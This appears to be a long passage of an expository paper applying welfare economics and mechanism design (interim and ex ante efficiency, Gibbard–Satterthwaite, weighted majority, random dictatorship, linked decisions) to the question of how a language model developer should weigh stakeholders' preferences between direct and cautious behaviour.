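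People may also disagree about the comparison itself. A developer could ask a panel how much each group has at stake and try to merge the answers, but Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, finds that a version of Arrow's problem returns. Under mild conditions, if the panel's comparisons cover only levels and differences, the only way to merge them is to adopt one member's view. If the comparisons have a ratio scale, they can be merged by raising each to a power and multiplying the results. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, concede that the theory cannot settle such disputes, because whoever uses it must first choose the utilities to compare. But panel members can agree on what to do without agreeing on $k$. If their values for $k$ are 0.5, 1 and 3, all of them should choose the cautious model.

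## Welfare weights when types are private

So far the developer has known who is mild and who is strong, and has only had to decide how to compare them. In practice it must commit to a rule while each person's type is still private. Whether the rule looks good can then depend on whether it is judged *ex ante* (before anyone knows their type), *interim* (when each person knows only their own) or *ex post* (when all types are known). Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, obtained by applying the Pareto principle at each stage, with and without requiring that people have an incentive to report honestly. Each stage allows a different kind of welfare weight.

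### What the weights may depend on

Suppose the developer and the stakeholders agree on how likely each type profile $\theta$ is. A rule $a(\cdot)$ picks a behaviour, or a lottery over behaviours, for every profile. The three objectives are

$$\text{ex ante:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,u_i\big(a(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{interim:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i(\theta_i)\,u_i\big(a(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]$$

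$$\text{ex post:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i(\theta)\,u_i\big(a(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]$$

A person's weight is constant in the ex ante objective, may vary with their own type in the interim objective, and may vary with everyone's types in the ex post objective. If there are finitely many types and behaviours, a rule is efficient at a given stage exactly when it maximises that stage's objective for some positive weights. This is the supporting-hyperplane result again, applied to each stage's list of utilities. The ex ante list has one entry per person. The interim list has one entry for each possible type of each person, so the mild and strong types of one person are treated as two people.

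A constant welfare weight is a special case of a weight that depends on a person's type, which is a special case of a weight that depends on everyone's types. Every ex ante efficient rule is therefore interim efficient, and every interim efficient rule is ex post efficient. An example with three people shows why neither converse holds. Each person independently has a 60% chance of being mild and a 40% chance of being strong.

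| Rule | Chance of directness for a mild person | Chance of caution for a strong person | Expected gain before knowing one's type | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct if exactly one or all three are mild | 52% | 52% | 0.27 | ex post only |
| Direct if at least two are mild | 84% | 64% | 0.36 | interim and ex post |
| Direct only if all three are mild | 36% | 100% | 0.44 | at every stage |

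Under majority rule, for example, a mild person gets directness unless both others are strong, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The expected gain is 0.12 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.64, or about 0.36.

The top rule in the table is perverse, since it chooses directness for one mild person and caution for two. It is still ex post efficient, because in every profile a different choice would hurt somebody. But people who know only their own type, mild or strong, would all prefer majority rule. People who don't yet know their own types would prefer the bottom rule to majority rule, because the bottom rule protects each of them when they have the most to lose.

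Weights of 4 for mild types and 1 for strong types produce majority rule. With two mild people and one strong person, directness scores 2 × 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 and caution scores 1. With one mild person and two strong people, directness scores 0.8 and caution scores 2. Equal weights produce the bottom rule, since with two mild people and one strong person, directness then scores 0.4 and caution scores 1.

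### The same weights in a large population

If $n$ people each have the same chances and $k$ of them turn out to be mild, then with equal ex ante weights the model should be direct only if $0.2k > n-k$, which requires more than 83⅓% of people to be mild. The chance of this is 4.6% among ten people and less than two in a million among a hundred. In a large population, the share of mild people is almost certain to be close to 60%, so equal ex ante weights select the cautious model.

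With interim weights of 4 and 1, the condition becomes $0.8k > n-k$, so directness needs only 55.6% of people to be mild. The chance of that is 63% with ten people, 82% with a hundred and about 99.8% with a thousand. Directness scores 0.6 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.48 per person and caution scores 0.40, so these weights select the direct model.

The threshold is still a ratio of 10/3. Private types cause no loss as long as the developer knows the population shares, but they cause a loss when people's stakes are uncertain.

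### Adding incentive constraints

Suppose there are two people. One is mild and gains 0.2 from directness, as usual. The other wants caution and has a stake of either 1 or 0.1, with equal probability. Only the second person knows which, and there are no payments.

| Rule | Mild person | Other person, stake 1 | Other person, stake 0.1 | Other person, before knowing | Honest reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
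| Cautious only if the stake is 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| Always cautious | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | yes |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 | yes |

With equal weights, the best rule if stakes were known would be to be cautious only when the second person's stake is 1, for an expected total of 0.6. But if their stake were 0.1, they would claim a stake of 1 to get caution. The second person wants as high a chance of caution as possible whatever their stake, so an incentive compatible rule must give both types the same chance. Among such rules, always being cautious has the highest expected total, 0.55.

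A rule is *incentive efficient* if no other incentive compatible rule improves on it. At the interim stage, *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) requires that no other mechanism be at least as good for all types of all players and better for at least one type. By the same argument as before, a rule that is incentive efficient ex ante is also incentive efficient at the interim and ex post stages. Classical efficiency ignores the incentive constraints, so a classically efficient rule may be unusable, like the one in the top row. If a classically efficient rule is incentive compatible, it is also incentive efficient, because no rule improves on it, incentive compatible or not. But an incentive-efficient rule can be classically inefficient, as the coin toss is. No incentive compatible rule improves on the coin toss for both people, yet before the stake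 is known, the rule in the top row is better for the second person and just as good for the first.

Incentive constraints also stop the developer from maximising the weighted sum separately for each profile, because what it does when the stake is 0.1 limits what it can do when the stake is 1.

We can express this limit as a change in the weights. Let $c_H$ and $c_L$ be the chances of caution when the stake is high and low. The expected total is

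$$\tfrac12\big[c_H+0.2(1-c_H)\big]+\tfrac12\big[0.1\,c_L+0.2(1-c_L)\big],$$

and honesty by the low-stake type requires $c_L\ge c_H$. The standard method for such problems puts a price on the constraint, here 0.05, and adds $0.05(c_L-c_H)$ to the total. The developer can then maximise freely, as if the high stake were 0.9 and the low stake 0.2. Caution wins at 0.9 and ties with directness at 0.2, so always being cautious is optimal. A developer who began with equal weights ends up acting as though the low-stake type had a weight of 2 and the high-stake type a weight of 0.9.

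Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, calls such adjusted figures *virtual utilities*. In his terms, the low-stake type here would "jeopardize" the high-stake one. His example is a seller who knows the quality of the goods when the buyer doesn't. A unit is worth $40 to the seller if it is good and $20 if it is bad, and the buyer values a good unit at $50. In one incentive-efficient mechanism, a seller of bad goods sells everything at $30, while a seller of good ones sells only a third of the stock, at $50. Sellers with bad goods then earn an average of $10 a unit whether they lie or not, so they have no reason to lie. The seller keeps two thirds of the good stock although the buyer values it more, but the seller's virtual valuation of a good unit is $50, so further trade would produce no gain on the adjusted figures.

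### Why randomising is usually inefficient

The coin toss in the table is inefficient because it allocates the same effort to both stakes. In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) prove that rules that randomise a lot are usually inefficient. They judge outcomes ex ante against all feasible alternatives, including those for which honest reports could not be obtained. They start from the fact that ex ante efficiency requires the same weights to support an outcome in every state of the world, whereas ex post efficiency allows different positive weights in each state.

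Randomising between two behaviours requires the weighted sum to be the same for both. For a tie, the mild person's weight must be five times the second person's when the second person's stake is 1, but half the second person's when that stake is 0.1. No single pair of weights satisfies both conditions, so tossing a coin in both states is inefficient, even though it is ex post efficient in each.

The general result counts such ties. Suppose there are $k$ people and $m$ states, and the rule uses $s_\omega$ different behaviours with positive probability in state $\omega$. Then, generically, the rule can be efficient only if

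$$\sum_{\omega} s_\omega < k+m .$$

Each behaviour beyond the first in a state adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. Only the ratios between the $k$ weights matter, so they can satisfy at most $k-1$ unrelated equations. The coin toss uses two behaviours in each of two states, for a total of four, which violates the bound because the total must be less than 2 + 2. With infinitely many states, each with probability zero by itself, efficient outcomes generically involve no randomisation except in a set of states with probability zero.

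"Generically" means that exceptions require exact coincidences among the payoffs. The original two-behaviour example has such a coincidence. If each mild person always gains 0.2 and each strong person always gains 1, a ratio of 10/3 supports a lottery in every state, and randomising is efficient. Avoiding randomisation does not guarantee efficiency either. A rule that was cautious at a stake of 0.1 and direct at a stake of 1 would use one behaviour in each state but would still be inefficient.

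Randomising can help a designer get honest reports, even when it makes the outcome inefficient. Arieli and colleagues apply their theorem to a problem that Antonio Miralles studied in 2012, in which a planner allocates two indivisible objects without payments. When everybody prefers the same object, the incentive compatible rule with the highest welfare uses lotteries to find out who wants it most. Those lotteries need different weights in different profiles, so the outcome is inefficient. This inefficiency comes from private information and is not a reason to drop the lotteries, because a planner who has to rely on people's reports cannot achieve the better outcomes.

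For a language model, we could treat the states as kinds of prompt. A model that is direct half the time on every subject will usually be worse for its stakeholders than one that is direct on the subjects where directness matters most to them and cautious on the rest. Models trained with a KL penalty give some probability to every answer the base model could give, so by this standard they nearly always randomise too much. The theorem does not quantify the welfare lost, and randomising among paraphrases that everybody values equally loses none.

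### People who already know their values

When a company deploys a model, most of its users already know whether they want blunt answers, so no one can offer them a choice of rule before they find out. That favours assessing rules at the interim stage, at least if the aim is to find one people could accept. A mild person who is told that they would have agreed to caution before knowing their type can reasonably reply that they were never offered that choice.

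Timing matters for bargaining too. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient deal. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, notes arguments in the same spirit for expecting good results when people commit to a mechanism before they observe their private information. It is too late for stakeholders in a deployed model to make such a commitment.

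Agreement at the interim stage is also harder to interpret than it seems. Suppose our three people are using the rule that is direct only if all are mild, and all three are mild, which has a 21.6% chance. Each expects a 36% chance of directness under this rule and 84% under majority rule, so if someone proposes majority rule, all three will vote for it. The existing rule is still efficient at every stage, because the change would hurt strong types, though none of these three is one. A mild person who thought further ahead would see that the vote can be unanimous only if the others are mild too, in which case both rules choose directness and the change gains nothing. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which people unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. They call rules that can resist this *durable*, and prove that some efficient rules are durable.

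Interim efficiency permits too much to settle the choice between models. In a large population, it allows any positive ratio between the mild and strong weights, so either model qualifies. A developer needs a further reason to choose, and the ex ante objective with equal weights supplies one because it treats a person's chance of being mild and chance of being strong impartially. This applies Harsanyi's observer to types instead of identities. Because ex ante efficient rules are also interim efficient, using these weights never leaves an improvement that all types would accept. However, the developer should not present the result as something that mild users consented to.

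The ex ante objective also relies on a comparison that the interim one avoids. It adds 0.2 for a person's mild type to 1 for the same person's strong type, which is no easier to justify than adding them across two people. Someone who is certain of their values has never been the other type, so they have no experience to tell them how to weigh one against the other. If such comparisons are meaningless, interim efficiency is the strongest efficiency standard a developer can use.

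When each person's needs vary from one question to the next, as they commonly do, the ex ante stage is more than a thought experiment. If each user wants directness on 60% of occasions and caution on 40%, with the same gains as before, then everybody is better off with the cautious model over a year of use and can say so from experience. The objection to ex ante weights applies only to the extent that types are lasting differences between people. A developer could question the same people repeatedly to find out whether their types mostly last or mostly change with the occasion. *Efficiency and Incentive Compatibility in Differential Information Economies* makes the general point that no single definition of efficiency works in every environment.

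### What a rule can tell apart

Weights that depend on types are useful only if the rule can respond to types. The information restriction requires a rule to give the same weights and outcomes to any types or states it cannot tell apart. Economists have worked out two versions of this restriction, one based on what people would choose and the other on what they can prove.

*Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) studies a designer who wants to be safe from bad predictions about behaviour, and so assumes only that people avoid any report that does worse than some other report whatever the others do, that they expect others to avoid such reports, and so on. "Virtual" implementation means getting the intended outcome with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If there are three or more people and they know everything about one another, the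 designer can achieve this for any rule, under very weak conditions. Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) credit Abreu and Matsushima with proving that when types are private, a rule must satisfy both incentive compatibility and a condition now called *Abreu–Matsushima measurability*.

The check for this condition starts with all of each person's possible types in one group. It first separates types that rank lotteries over the outcomes differently. It then separates any remaining types that would choose differently between lotteries whose outcomes depend on which groups the *other* people are in, and repeats this step until nothing more separates. The rule is measurable if it treats any two types still in the same group alike.

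For example, suppose a mild person's gain from directness could be 0.2 or 0.8. The difference matters because at 0.8 directness would give higher average welfare, 0.48 against 0.40. But with only two behaviours available, both types want the highest chance of directness, so they rank every lottery the same way. If they also have the same beliefs about other people, they never separate, and no measurable rule can respond to the difference between them.

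A further outcome that both types value equally, such as a gift worth 0.5, could separate them. The 0.2 type would take the gift instead of a direct model, and the 0.8 type would refuse it. A difference in beliefs could also separate them. Suppose the 0.8 type thinks a neighbour is 90% likely to be mild, and the 0.2 type thinks this is 20% likely. Mild and strong neighbours want different models, so the designer can tell them apart at the start and then offer a choice between "direct if your neighbour is mild, otherwise cautious" and the reverse. The 0.8 type would pick the first offer, expecting a 90% chance of a direct model, and the 0.2 type would pick the second, expecting an 80% chance.

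Such failures are rarer when there are more alternatives. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, found that with at least three alternatives, any incentive compatible rule is generically implementable in this approximate sense, even if the designer knows little about people's beliefs beyond their first-order beliefs about one another's payoffs. A choice between two behaviours is therefore close to the worst case. The restriction also depends on how much the designer assumes. *Virtual Bayesian Implementation* gives an example of a rule that a designer can implement if people play an equilibrium, but not under Abreu and Matsushima's weaker assumption about behaviour.

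The evidence-based condition is for cases where preferences reveal nothing. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman proposed it in 2012, and Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, illustrate it with a government deciding on a building project. The government wants to approve the project if the environmental threat is low, shrink it if the threat is medium, and scrap it if the threat is high. A construction firm and an environmental organisation both know the threat level. The firm always wants to build and the organisation always wants to stop it, so the government can learn about the threat from their documents but not from their preferences.

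| True threat | What the firm can prove | What the organisation can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Low | nothing | nothing |
| Medium | the threat isn't low | nothing |
| High | the threat is high | the threat is high |

A rule satisfies this condition if it picks the same outcome in any two states when each person's evidence is the same in both. No two rows of the table match, so the government may aim for a different decision in each. If the firm had no document in the medium case, the first two rows would be identical, and any working rule would have to make the same decision in both.

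Banerjee and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient for implementation in Nash equilibrium, whatever people's preferences, provided that the government can threaten fines, which nobody pays in equilibrium. The organisation can't get away with claiming a high threat when the threat is medium, even though nobody can refute that claim directly. If the threat really were high, the claim that it was medium would be refutable, and the mechanism's fines rely on that difference.

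The person whose stake in caution is either 1 or 0.1 always wants more caution, like the organisation, so asking which of the two models they prefer cannot reveal their type. A document could, such as a medical record that only people with the high stake have. Banerjee and colleagues assume that everyone involved knows the true state, which is reasonable for a firm and a campaign group arguing over one site, but much less so for millions of users who know nothing of each other's health.

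### Weights that depend on observable traits

Often a developer can't learn people's types from their choices or from proof, but does know something that correlates with those types, such as people's occupations or the service through which they use the model. Economists who study redistribution face this problem when a government sells or gives away a scarce good. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) give each person three characteristics: a willingness to pay for quality, which only that person observes; a label that everyone can see; and a social welfare weight that the designer does not directly observe.

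The designer can still estimate the weight. Write $\lambda$ for a person's weight, $i$ for their label, $r$ for their willingness to pay, and $u$ for their gain under the mechanism. The mechanism can respond only to the label and to whatever people reveal about $r$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda u]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda\mid i,r]\;u\,\big].$$

The average weight of people with the same label and willingness to pay replaces each person's unknown weight. If poor people tend to offer less for a good because they have less money, a low offer is evidence of a high weight. A price below the market-clearing level, or no price at all, may then improve equity enough to justify some lost surplus. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) derives the best mechanism for cases where the weight falls as willingness to pay rises. In some of these cases, the mechanism leaves certain consumers with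 exactly the goods and utility they would have had in an unregulated market.

This could justify weights of 4 and 1. Suppose the 0.2 and the 1 in the two-behaviour example came from asking people what they would pay, and a dollar means four times as much to a typical mild person as to a typical strong one. Then the mild people's gains should count four times as much, and the direct model is the better choice. If the numbers already measure welfare, this argument doesn't apply, because the weights would correct for poverty a second time.

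Labels alone are much less powerful than labels combined with reports. Suppose a developer wants to give mild types a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 1, but cannot observe or elicit types. It knows only that half the population belongs to group A, which is 90% mild, and half to group B, which is 30% mild. The average weight is therefore 3.7 in group A and 1.9 in group B. If the developer applies each average to everyone in the group, caution beats directness by 0.85 to 0.39, whereas under the intended weights directness would win by 0.48 to 0.40. The averages mislead because weight and stake vary together within each group. The equation above avoids this error by conditioning on $r$ as well as on the label.

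To select the direct model using group weights alone, the developer would have to count each member of A more than eight times as much as each member of B. A group favours directness on average only if more than 83⅓% of its members are mild. If the correlation were weaker, with 80% of A and 40% of B mild, caution would have the higher average gain in both groups, and no positive group weights could select the direct model.

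A developer that knows the share of each type in each group from good survey data, and has already chosen a weight for each type, can simply calculate the weighted total, without giving the same weight to everyone who shares a label. Group weights are then most useful for correcting for over- or underrepresentation in the data. For example, OpenAI's researchers suggested giving extra weight to annotators from an affected minority. This would help to the extent that those annotators have similar stakes to the affected people, but it would not help a strong person whom the developer had put in a mostly mild group.

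## Honest reports without payments

Applying welfare weights requires honest figures for people's stakes. When a developer can neither observe those stakes nor infer them from group data, it has to ask, and people who know how it will use their answers may not answer truthfully. Without payments, a developer can usually learn which behaviour each person prefers, but very little about how much they care.

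### Why a weighted sum invites exaggeration

Suppose the developer asks everybody to rate each behaviour from 0 to 1 and trains the AI to adopt the one with the highest weighted total. Raising your favourite's rating can only help it win, and lowering your least favourite's rating can only hurt its chances. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) proves that anyone whose weight is positive and at most half the total does strictly better on average by rating their favourite 1 and their least favourite 0. The gain is strict because other people's ratings are uncertain, so the extra points always have some chance of deciding the outcome.

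In the two-behaviour example, a mild person's honest ratings are 0.2 for directness and 0 for caution. If everyone stretches their ratings to the ends of the scale, each mild person reports 1 for directness, the strong people's ratings don't change, and directness wins by 60 to 40. Summing the ratings now gives the same result as a majority vote, and average welfare falls from 0.40 to 0.12.

Preference labels create the same incentive less obviously, because the developer can tell that someone's preference is weak only if their choices are inconsistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller always gains by exaggerating the strength of their preferences further, however much they already exaggerate. In the two-behaviour example, if everybody picks their own favourite every time, the share of labels for directness rises from 43.75% to 60%.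 If a model reproduces these shares in its answers, average welfare is about 0.28 with honest labels and 0.232 with exaggerated ones.

### The impossibility theorems

The best-known limit is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings into a single winner. If people may hold any ranking, at least three options can win, and the rule is strategyproof, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's favourite wins whatever the others report.

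The colour example from the discussion of pooled labels shows how an ordinary voting rule can reward a dishonest report. Under the Borda count, red beats blue by 7 to 6, although three of the five people rank blue first and red second. If one of those three moves red below green, red's score falls to 6 and ties with blue. That person has lied about red and green, which they hardly cared about, to improve blue's chances.

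With only two options the theorem doesn't apply. Majority rule is then strategyproof, because voting against your favourite never helps it.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that even among rules that use chance, the only strategyproof ones are *random dictatorships*, provided that there are three or more options and the rule always picks an option when everybody ranks it first. A random dictatorship draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that person's favourite. In 1980 Aanund Hylland extended the result from rules that use rankings to rules that ask for utilities, so a developer that insists on strategyproofness gains nothing by asking how strongly people feel.

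Strategyproofness requires honesty to be each person's best choice whatever other people report. Incentive compatibility, also called *Bayesian* incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be best given what each person expects of the others. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that even under this weaker standard, an ex ante efficient rule must be a dictatorship. Their theorem covers any number of people and options, including two, and allows people's types to be correlated.

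The proof uses the fact that ex ante efficient rules maximise a weighted sum with constant weights. Unless one person holds all the weight, someone holds a positive share of at most half, and that person gains by exaggerating.

The theorem assumes that every combination of utilities is possible. In the earlier example with three people, the rule "direct only if all three are mild" was efficient at every stage, and nobody could gain by lying about their type. The theorem does not apply to that rule because every mild person gained exactly 0.2 and every strong person exactly 1, so nobody had a private stake to exaggerate.

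### Two behaviours with uncertain stakes

The stakes can also vary. A mild person might gain either 0.1 or 0.3 from directness, and a strong person either 0.5 or 1.5 from caution, with equal chances in each case. The averages are still 0.2 and 1. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, show that the best rule for problems of this kind, with two options, independent types and no payments, is a weighted majority vote. Each vote is weighted by the average gain of a person who votes that way.

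To see why, let $v_i$ be person $i$'s gain from directness over caution, which is negative if they prefer caution, and let $p(v)$ be the probability that the rule picks directness. As in the earlier two-person example, an incentive compatible rule can't reward a larger claim, so claims of 0.1 and 0.3 must lead to the same expected probability, and so must claims of 0.5 and 1.5. Because the probability doesn't vary with the stake, we can replace each stake with its average:

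$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i v_i\,p(v)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i m_i\,p(v)\Big],$$

where $m_i$ is 0.2 if person $i$ prefers directness and −1 if they prefer caution. The right side is largest when the rule picks directness exactly when the $m_i$ add up to more than zero. That is the same condition as with known stakes and equal ex ante weights: the direct model needs more than five sixths of the votes. This rule asks only which behaviour each person prefers, and nobody can gain by voting against their favourite.

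Ignoring reported intensity loses little value when there are three people, each with a 60% chance of being mild. A developer who knew everyone's stakes would overrule the vote only when two mild people gain 0.3 each from directness, for a total of 0.6, and the strong person gains only 0.5 from caution. This happens 5.4% of the time, and the wrong choice loses 0.1 in total value.

Azrieli and Kim also prove that a rule is incentive efficient at the interim stage exactly when it is a weighted majority rule. Different interim weights lead to different thresholds, such as the 55.6% that came from weights of 4 and 1. Equal votes are one choice among many, and Azrieli (2015) shows that the welfare loss from using them grows as stakes become more unequal, in a precise sense of "unequal".

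The developer needs to know the averages before the vote. It has to estimate them from evidence such as records of past harm, because the voters would have a reason to inflate them if asked. The harder problem is that the averages may be uncertain. Suppose caution is worth the same amount to every strong person, but the developer doesn't know whether that amount is 1 or 0.1. People's stakes are then correlated, and the argument above fails because it relied on independence. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a result by Patrick Schmitz and Thomas Tröger that some incentive compatible rules can beat majority rule when types are correlated. A developer seems more likely to face correlated stakes, because it is usually unsure how serious a kind of harm is, and the answer affects a whole group at once.

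A second complication is that the rule may have to be anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's reports never changes the outcome. In *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) let the distribution of stakes differ from person to person. An ordinary majority rule is still best with two people, but with three or more, some rules that use reported intensities do better than any rule that uses votes alone. An anonymous rule can't give more weight to people known to have more at stake, and reported intensities may partly make up for this. Pooled labels are anonymous in this sense, so the case for ignoring intensity is weaker for them than for labels with names attached.

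With three or more options, a rule can elicit some information about intensity. Most voting theory assumes that rules use only rankings and are strategyproof. The economist Semin Kim points out that these two assumptions together greatly restrict the choice of rules. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite Kim's later proof that an incentive compatible rule can achieve higher total welfare than any rule based on rankings alone. Such a rule can respond to how people compare a middling option with a lottery between their best and worst ones. It still cannot detect whether the whole range from worst to best matters more to one person than to another, which is the difference between people with mild and strong preferences.

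### Making claims costly

Another way to test a claim is to attach a burden to it, such as a long form or a waiting period. Nobody receives the time or effort the claimant gives up, so it is wasted. *Efficient Voting with Penalties* (Kwiek, 2017) finds that with two options, such penalties are worth using only if people differ enough in how strongly they care about the outcome. Otherwise the best rule is a weighted majority vote with weights known in advance.

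The two-person example, in which one person gains 0.2 from directness and the other's stake in caution is either 1 or 0.1, illustrates both cases. Suppose the model is cautious only if the second person completes a form that takes 0.1 worth of effort. At the low stake the form isn't worth completing, so the expected total is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.2, or 0.55. Always being cautious also gives 0.55, so the form doesn't raise the total. If the low stake were 0.05, a form taking 0.05 worth of effort would be enough to deter false claims, and the expected total would be 0.575 with the form and 0.525 if the model were always cautious.

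### Random dictatorship

In the two-behaviour example, a random dictatorship that gives every stakeholder an equal chance chooses the direct behaviour with probability 0.6. The Nash product does the same, so average welfare is again 0.232. The table compares random dictatorship with other rules in a large population where 60% of stakeholders are mild.

| Rule | Average welfare | Do people have a reason to lie? |
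|---|---|---|
| Sum of reported gains, if everybody is honest | 0.40 | yes |
| Direct only with more than five sixths of the votes | 0.40 | no |
| Toss a coin | 0.26 | no |
| Random dictatorship | 0.232 | no |
| Majority vote | 0.12 | no |

A random dictatorship gives minorities some influence and doesn't require the developer to know how much anyone has at stake. But it does worse than a coin toss here, because the person drawn is more likely to be one of the 60% who have little at stake.

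Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no limit, whatever fixed chance each person has of being drawn, as long as the welfare measure counts more than one person. A case with two people and two subjects shows how the proof works. One person gains 1.01 if the model is cautious about medicine and 0.99 if it is cautious about politics. The other gains 0.99 if it is direct about medicine and 1.01 if it is direct about politics. The best model is cautious about medicine and direct about politics, for a total of 2.02. Each person's ideal model takes their side on both subjects, for a total of 2.00. Tossing a coin on each subject also gives 2.00 on average, so a random dictatorship achieves none of the possible improvement over a coin toss. The general proof combines a large conflict, which cancels out in the total, with a slight preference that everybody shares. Each person's ideal model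 takes that person's side in the conflict, and only a compromise satisfies the shared preference.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero welfare at the level achieved by answering at random, so "almost all attainable welfare" means almost all of the improvement over that level. In the example, the loss is 1% of the total of 2.02 but 100% of the improvement. Their choice of zero is reasonable for comparing training methods, but for a developer who cares about the absolute amount, the theorem does not show that random dictatorship is always disastrous.

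They also estimated the loss on four sets of real choices, compared with the model that has the highest average welfare and using the same zero point.

| Choices about | Share of attainable welfare lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Which organisation should get donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
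| Whom a vehicle should spare in a crash | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. The estimates treat consistent choices as strong preferences, so careful participants get more weight than careless ones. The estimates also assume everyone chose honestly.

The same paper connects random dictatorship with ordinary RLHF. If each person always labels in favour of the answer they prefer, and everybody labels the same share of each kind of comparison, then a model that reproduces the label shares gives everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, so nobody can gain by mislabelling. Pooled labels are therefore safe from exaggeration only when they contain no information about how strongly people prefer an answer. Even then, the result holds only if the model is choosing between two answers and reproduces the label shares. If training instead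 pushes the model towards the highest reward among three or more answers, the rule is close to a Borda count, which people can manipulate as in the colour example.

### Medians on a single scale

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but some decisions don't require that assumption. Suppose the developer is choosing a level of caution from 0 to 10. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each person has an ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side.

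Suppose three people's ideal levels are 2, 3 and 10. If the developer trains to the average, which is 5, the person at 3 can report 0 and bring it down to 4. If the developer trains to the median, which is 3, nobody can gain by lying. The person at 2 would like a lower level, but any report up to 3 leaves the median at 3, and a higher one raises it. Similarly, the person at 10 would like a higher level, but a false report can only lower the median or leave it unchanged.

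Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that there is a family of such rules. Each takes the median of the $n$ reported levels and $n-1$ extra levels that the designer fixes in advance. These are the only rules that use just people's ideal levels, treat everyone alike, are strategyproof and always pick a Pareto efficient level. A designer can use the extra levels to build in knowledge about stakes. With twelve people, for example, the designer could put ten of the eleven extra levels at full caution and one at full directness. The median of all 23 levels is then full directness only if at least eleven of the twelve people ask for it, which is the same as the five-sixths rule.

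Without such adjustments, the median, like a vote, does not reflect how strongly people feel. If 60% of people most prefer full directness, the median is full directness, however much is at stake for the rest. Preferences may also not be single-peaked. For example, a user who would accept either a blunt answer or a thorough warning, but finds vague hedging useless, likes the middle of the scale least.

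### Linking many decisions

A developer who makes many decisions at once can limit how often each person claims to care a lot, as Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed in 2007. Each person reports a type (here, how much they care) for every decision, but across all the decisions they must report each type as often as the known probabilities predict. According to Kikuchi and Koriyama's summary of the result, a designer who links enough independent copies of a problem can get as close as they like to any ex ante efficient rule.

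In the two-person example, always being cautious gives an expected total of 0.55, and knowing the second person's stake would raise it to 0.60. Suppose the same two people face many such decisions, perhaps about different kinds of prompt. The second person must mark exactly half of them as important, and the model is cautious on those. That person would like caution everywhere but can't have it, so they mark the decisions where their stake is 1.

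| Number of linked decisions | Expected total per decision |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.488 |
| 14 | 0.553 |
| 100 | 0.582 |
| 10,000 | 0.598 |

The remaining loss comes from chance. In a hundred decisions, the number with a high stake typically differs from fifty by about four, so the second person has to mislabel about four of them. With only two decisions, mislabeling is so frequent that linking is worse than always being cautious.

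This is the most promising way around the impossibility theorems for language models, because they handle many kinds of prompt. A developer could let each annotator mark ten comparisons in every hundred as important. But the method only compares each person's decisions with one another, so a patient for whom every medical answer matters would get the same ten marks as somebody for whom none does. It therefore works for stakes that change from one occasion to the next, but not for lasting differences between people. For those differences, it resembles rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range. The developer also needs to know how often high stakes occur to set the right quota.

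### Menus and votes on each prompt

A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite item from a menu of possible model behaviours, where each person's menu depends only on what the *others* report. Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt this result from work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. Under such a rule, lying can't change your menu, and it can't get you a better item from it. Conversely, under any strategyproof rule, your menu can be defined as everything you could bring about by varying your report. Since honesty is always best, the honest outcome must be your favourite on that menu.

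Under majority rule with eleven voters, your menu contains both behaviours if the other ten split evenly, and one behaviour otherwise. The lemma also shows what is wrong with adding up reported gains. In the earlier example with six mild people and four strong ones, any of the six could get directness by claiming a gain above 3, so each of them has both behaviours on their menu. But an honest report of 0.2 gets them caution, which they like less.

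The lemma doesn't give a way to find menus that fit together, so that a single model is everyone's favourite item at once. Nobody has an explicit description of all the rules that achieve this. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore look at a simpler family, in which people vote separately on the two possible answers to each prompt the model will face. The rule turns these votes into a probability for each answer, and an extra vote for an answer never lowers its probability. They prove that every such rule is strategyproof and follows the population's wishes when everybody agrees. If a person's welfare is an average over prompts, each of their votes affects only one term of the average, and an honest vote makes that term as large as they can make it. Hylland's theorem doesn't apply because welfare of this form excludes many of the preferences the theorem allows. Random dictatorship also belongs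 to the family, with each answer's probability equal to its share of the votes.

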